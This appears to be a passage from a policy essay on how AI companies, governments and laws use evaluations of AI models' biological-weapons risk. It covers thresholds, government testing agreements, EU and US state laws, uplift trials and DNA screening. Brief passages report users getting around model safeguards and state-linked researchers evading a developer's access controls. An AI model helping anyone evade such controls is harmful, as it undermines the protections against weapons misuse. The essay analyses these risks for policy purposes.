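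Anterola and colleagues do not put numbers into the formula for biology because they find the evidence too thin for a defensible limit. An attack requires a series of steps, and existing tests mostly cover the early ones, where the main obstacle is information. Some of the later, physical steps have no agreed tests of AI's effect. A model that makes planning much easier may add little to the chance of success if the later steps remain very hard. But attackers can sometimes choose among several routes past an obstacle. If three independent routes each work 10% of the time, the chance that at least one works is 27%, so an estimate based on a single route would be too low.

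So even if companies worded their lower thresholds identically, rather than just similarly, they could still disagree about whether a model meets them. Anthropic would prefer outside bodies, eventually with legal authority, to judge each developer's argument for safety. This would make it easier to take account of new kinds of evidence than using a fixed score, which companies might also learn to train their models towards. But Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and reviewers may too.

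Companies could start comparing results before they agree on a limit. If one evaluator ran the same tests on their models, with equal access and the same safeguards switched off, outsiders could at least see when two companies had responded differently to similar abilities. SecureBio's public dashboard already does part of this for benchmarks. The higher thresholds mostly depend on expert exercises, which would be harder to share because they are expensive and much of their content is secret.

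## How governments and laws use the results

Unlike a company's decision about a test result, a law can bind every developer. It can require developers to run a test, publish a policy or achieve a particular result. Requiring a result is the hardest to justify, because lawmakers would have to know which score separates a safe model from a dangerous one, and no evaluation has established such a score.

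### Government testers

The British government founded its AI Security Institute in November 2023. The institute has agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to test their models before release. Its staff reportedly found several serious weaknesses in one model that could have helped someone develop biological weapons, and the developer fixed them before release. But the institute has no legal power to demand access to a model or block its release. In July 2026 the government abolished the institute's parent department and moved the institute to the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet.

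Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. In May 2026, CAISI signed agreements to test unreleased models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, including in classified settings, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). Secrecy is useful in biology because officials can ask questions too dangerous for a public benchmark. In June, however, White House officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments, after more than 40 had appeared, according to *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026), a report by a small news site, The Standing. If so, secrecy also has a serious drawback, because outsiders lost one of the few sources of scores that did not depend on a developer's choice of evaluator.

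The change followed an executive order that President Trump signed on June 2. The order lets developers give government evaluators access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the order explicitly does not require a licence or advance approval. Companies agreed to the resulting framework in August, but the White House does not plan to publish it, according to Fortune (2026). The director of the National Security Agency decides which models it covers.

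It is unclear whether a model that was dangerous only in biology would be covered. The order provides for classified benchmarks of cyber capability and a classified threshold for coverage, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). According to sources quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework refers to national security risks without clearly defining them, and it excludes open models. That exclusion matters for biological risk because open-weight models are not far behind the leading models on most virology tests and nobody can recall them after release.

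Officials have also intervened without a settled process. The Commerce Department reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals from Fable, a model with strong hacking abilities, because officials feared that users could get around its safeguards. Anthropic withdrew the model worldwide until the department lifted the restrictions. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* warns that a similar scramble over biology would be more dangerous, because experts agree less on which abilities should cause alarm. According to *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), OpenAI later limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the government's request, so that officials could assess it. A voluntary system can therefore become close to compulsory at short notice, without a published standard for the developer to meet.

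### What the laws require

The European Union has the most demanding rules in force. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce any "systemic" risks. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how to comply. Developers who sign it must always assess whether a model could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They must also write a safety framework, decide in advance what level of risk they would accept, and send a report on each model to the EU's AI Office. They should normally use outside evaluators as well. Under the code, developers should not proceed if the risk is above the limit, but they set that limit themselves.

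GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, from October 2026, argues that developers have too much discretion. Their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ so much that regulators struggle to compare the results. Most evaluations also focus more on the public version of a model than on trusted-access programmes for vetted users. GovAI wants developers to evaluate those programmes and report uplift in a standard format. That format would need to include the scores of both the AI-assisted group and the comparison group, because the ratio between them can change with the marking scheme.

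California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires disclosure. A developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks and follow it. When it releases a new frontier model, it must summarise its risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators were involved. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes expert-level help with a biological weapon that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The law does not specify which test would reveal such a risk, so a developer could probably comply by promising a weak test, running it and reporting it honestly.

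New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would also have prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which is close to requiring a particular evaluation result. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that dropped the prohibition and brought it closer to California's law. The act takes effect in January 2027.

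Congress could still override both laws. A draft bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would suspend state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 is a list of policies, not a law, and does not oblige developers to submit models for evaluation. It calls for CAISI to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, including biological ones, and for a stronger system of AI evaluation in general.

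The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would have the Energy Department test the most powerful models. Developers that did not comply would face fines of at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) describes the condition for release in two ways, first as developers taking part in the testing and then as the model meeting safety criteria. Under the first reading, a model could do badly in the tests and still go on sale.

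The bill went to a Senate committee the day it was introduced and was still there in June 2026. In September its sponsors were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI legislation (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). By then there were several other proposals. A bipartisan House bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were working on another safety bill, according to reporting summarised in LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. In October, Senator Maria Cantwell published principles that include a federal role in testing (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing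 role in AI safety framework*, 2026). No federal law yet requires a biological test of an AI model.

| Measure | Test | Published policy | Particular result | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | Required, with methods largely up to the developer | Framework goes to the regulator | Risk must stay within the developer's own limit | In force, with enforcement powers from August 2026 |
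| California's SB 53 | Only what the developer's framework promises | Required | None | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Only what the developer's framework promises | Required | None | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| US AI Action Plan | Asks CAISI to test, but does not bind developers | None | None | Government policy |
| US order of June 2026 | Voluntary | None | None | Framework agreed but unpublished |
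| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Compulsory, by the Energy Department | None | Possibly | Not law |

### How the International AI Safety Report words its conclusions

Few officials have time to read the underlying studies, so the wording of official summaries matters. The most prominent summary, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, makes no specific policy recommendations. Its wording on biology is mostly careful. It states that AI systems can provide information relevant to weapons and that they match or beat experts on many benchmarks, but that "substantial uncertainty remains" about the effect on actual risk.

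The published evidence supports those statements, but two other passages go further than their sources. One describes a "real-world uplift study" in which AI provided "substantial assistance" with proxy tasks for acquiring a biological weapon. The source is Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4, and participants in that trial only wrote plans. The writers use "real-world" for any study that compares people with and without AI, but many readers will assume it means physical work.

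In the other passage, the writers conclude that controlled studies and new benchmarks suggest AI can give "substantially more weapons development assistance than the internet alone". They cite the same Anthropic report and the VCT. The VCT does not involve people working with a model, so it can't show that AI helps them more than the internet does. The writers do add that larger studies need to confirm the finding. Their chart of progress on weapons-related benchmarks uses only results published by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

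The report came out on February 3, 2026, shortly before the results of the industry-funded study of novices, the Active Site trial, appeared that same month. The trial found no evidence that AI helped novices complete the core laboratory tasks, while the Scale AI and SecureBio study, also from February, found a large gain on written tasks. These results therefore support the report's statement about uncertainty more than its statement about substantial assistance.

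Better evidence is slow to arrive because of legal risks and secrecy. Researchers who directly study how AI could help with weapons could break national security laws or the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons. Much of the data on what governments do with AI is also classified. Reviews based on public sources may therefore miss some of the most relevant evidence, and outsiders cannot tell in which direction it would change the conclusions.

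### Whether policy has gone further than the evidence

Peppin and colleagues had made a stronger criticism in 2024, arguing that governments were already building biological risk into their AI policies without a sound account of how AI would cause harm or reliable ways to test it.

The human studies available at the time were weak. Of the four that Peppin and colleagues compared, one had no internet-only group, and Anthropic had not published the number of participants or the statistical significance for another. The contractor Gryphon Scientific had been involved in three of the four.

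Peppin and colleagues also objected to rules based on computing power. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump has since revoked, set a lower computing threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences. But small models sometimes perform as well as larger ones, and whether a model counts as "biological" can depend on the mix of its training data. Such a threshold is easy to check but may be a poor measure of how dangerous a model is.

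Their main recommendation was to study the whole chain from malicious intent to the release of a harmful organism, including access to skills, materials and facilities. They wanted regulators to focus on models built for biology instead of treating all general-purpose models as a biological risk.

That last recommendation is less convincing now that general-purpose models can design proteins that bind their targets and agents can operate some specialised tools for their users, though unreliably. A policy that covered only biological models would miss both developments. The criticism of the methods still applies, because even the much more careful Active Site trial covered only a few steps of the chain, and Righetti's model of the whole chain relies largely on estimates.

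Peppin and colleagues were also too quick to draw reassurance from small studies. They concluded that the language models of 2024 did not meaningfully increase the risk, partly because the early RAND and OpenAI studies had found no significant uplift. Weak studies can't justify much reassurance if they can't justify a warning. The paper does describe biological harm from AI as a "future risk rather than an immediate threat" and warns readers not to dismiss it.

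### What waiting would cost

The paper's conclusion begins with Carl Sagan's maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. This is good advice for deciding what to believe, but a government also has to decide what to do before that evidence exists. It may impose useless restrictions on researchers if it acts early, but the harm may come first if it waits for proof. The International AI Safety Report calls this the "evidence dilemma".

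As with company safeguards, a less burdensome policy needs less evidence to justify it. Asking a developer to publish its test results imposes little burden, so it needs less evidence than barring thousands of virologists from a useful model. Peppin and colleagues wanted stronger evidence, but much of what they criticized was testing and research, which are the only ways to get it.

METR makes a similar distinction between building safeguards and switching them on. Recent biological classifiers probably took teams of engineers months to develop. A company that starts building safeguards only after a trial has found serious uplift will either delay its model or release it without adequate protection. Starting earlier also gives the company time to reduce false alarms.

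The delay could be long even with METR's proposed schedule of a trial about every six months. If a model were released at a random time, the next trial would start three months later on average. The Active Site trial took nearly eight months from its first session to publication. If the next trial took as long and the developer needed another six months to build safeguards, people would use the unprotected model for about 17 months. If the safeguards were ready in advance, that would fall to about 11 months, or less if the researchers warned the developer before publishing.

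METR argues for regular trials partly because benchmarks can no longer rule out danger by showing that models do worse than experts. Even a trial that finds little uplift is useful, because it shows how well novices do without AI, which specialists had disagreed about. Government institutes could run the trials, or AI companies could fund them jointly. METR does not want policy to depend on a trial alone, partly because other developers may later build tools that make a model more useful.

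Governments can also learn from attempted misuse. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had disrupted five potential cases of people using its models in ways that could support biological weapons, according to *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026). Two involved research that makes dangerous viruses more harmful in order to study them. Anthropic did not see the cases as a sign of an imminent threat, but it wrote that state-linked researchers "routinely evade our access controls", which no benchmark could have revealed. Such cases are hard to interpret, though, because the same work can have a peaceful purpose and a company can report only the misuse it detects.

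### Policies that depend on a test

Compulsory independent testing needs the least evidence if the law requires only that the test take place and that regulators see the result. The test has to be informative, but nobody has to agree on a passing score. SecureBio, which makes such tests and so has an interest, proposes a limited version in which the US government would require independent biological evaluations of any model it buys or uses. Developers that submitted their models and dealt with any problems found would get some protection from lawsuits. Virginia is studying a voluntary scheme in which expert bodies would check AI systems and award a seal of approval.

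Setting a passing score in law would need much stronger evidence. SecureBio's Bio Capabilities Index, which combines several benchmarks into one score, rises clearly across generations of models. But some newer models score lower than older ones from the same family because they refuse more questions. Under a law that used such a score as its limit, a capable model could pass because of safeguards that someone might later remove. A more basic problem, raised by a reader of SecureBio's essay, is how to prove that a model with a higher score makes a non-expert more dangerous in a real laboratory. Research on "correlates of uplift" has not yet resolved this.

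Some biosecurity specialists want governments to decide in advance what they will do if AI reaches a certain ability. Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official*, calls for clear triggers for action before a crisis that go beyond voluntary safeguards. RAND's *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (2026) develops this idea for biological tools into an "if-then" plan that links specific hazardous capabilities to policy responses. Its premise is that no existing mechanism ties protections to particular technical advances, and that current rules can't respond quickly when a new capability appears.

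An if-then plan does not require proof that the danger already exists, so it avoids part of the dispute between Peppin and colleagues and their critics. People who disagree about when a tool will reach a capability can still agree on what should happen when it does. The plan also makes it harder to move a threshold after a model has met it. But each trigger needs a test that can reliably detect the capability, and such tests barely exist for many biological tools.

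Even a good trial can trigger government action by mistake or fail to trigger it when it should. Suppose a government promised to act if a repeat of the Active Site trial found that AI raised the success rate by at least 15 percentage points, which METR gives as an example of larger uplift. With 77 participants in each group and a 6.6% success rate without AI, the results would be roughly as follows.

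| True gain from AI | Chance that a 15-point trigger trips | Chance that a 10-point trigger trips |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 2% | 14% |
| 10 points | 16% | 50% |
| 15 points | 50% | 82% |
| 20 points | 81% | 96% |

A 15-point trigger would miss a true gain of 20 points about one time in five. Lowering the trigger to 10 points would prevent most of these misses but cause more false alarms. If crossing the trigger only starts a second, larger trial, false alarms do little harm and the trigger should be low. If it takes a model off the market, a government would want to be surer that the gain is real.

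### Policies that do not depend on a score

Some protections work whether or not an attacker uses AI. Companies that make DNA to order can check what is being ordered and who is ordering it. The AI Action Plan calls for requiring institutions to use suppliers that do this screening, but only if the institutions receive federal research funding. The International AI Safety Report also lists better disease surveillance, cleaner indoor air, broad-spectrum antiviral drugs and safer laboratories. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, Harvard, 2026) includes screening in a wider programme to prevent, detect, trace and withstand biological attacks.

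Accidents are another reason for such measures. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* argues that AI will increase both the amount of biological work and the number of people doing it, including hobbyists and poorly funded laboratories with little safety training. Nearly all the evaluations described so far concern deliberate misuse, so a model could pass them all and still contribute to an accident by helping a well-meaning person attempt work they can't do safely.

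These measures also need evidence, mostly about whether they work. Screening also has to keep up with AI, since AI agents have outscored experts on the ABC-Bench task on screening. Government testers could therefore usefully evaluate screening systems as well as models.

Evaluations can influence how much a government spends. Righetti estimates that the yearly probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker or very small group is 0.15% without AI assistance and 1.0% with it. A measure that halved the probability would reduce it by 0.075 percentage points without AI assistance and by 0.5 with it, so the measure would be nearly seven times as valuable if AI gave that much help. A cheap measure may be worth having at either probability, but the decision on an expensive one, such as refitting the ventilation of most public buildings, could depend on which figure is closer to the truth.
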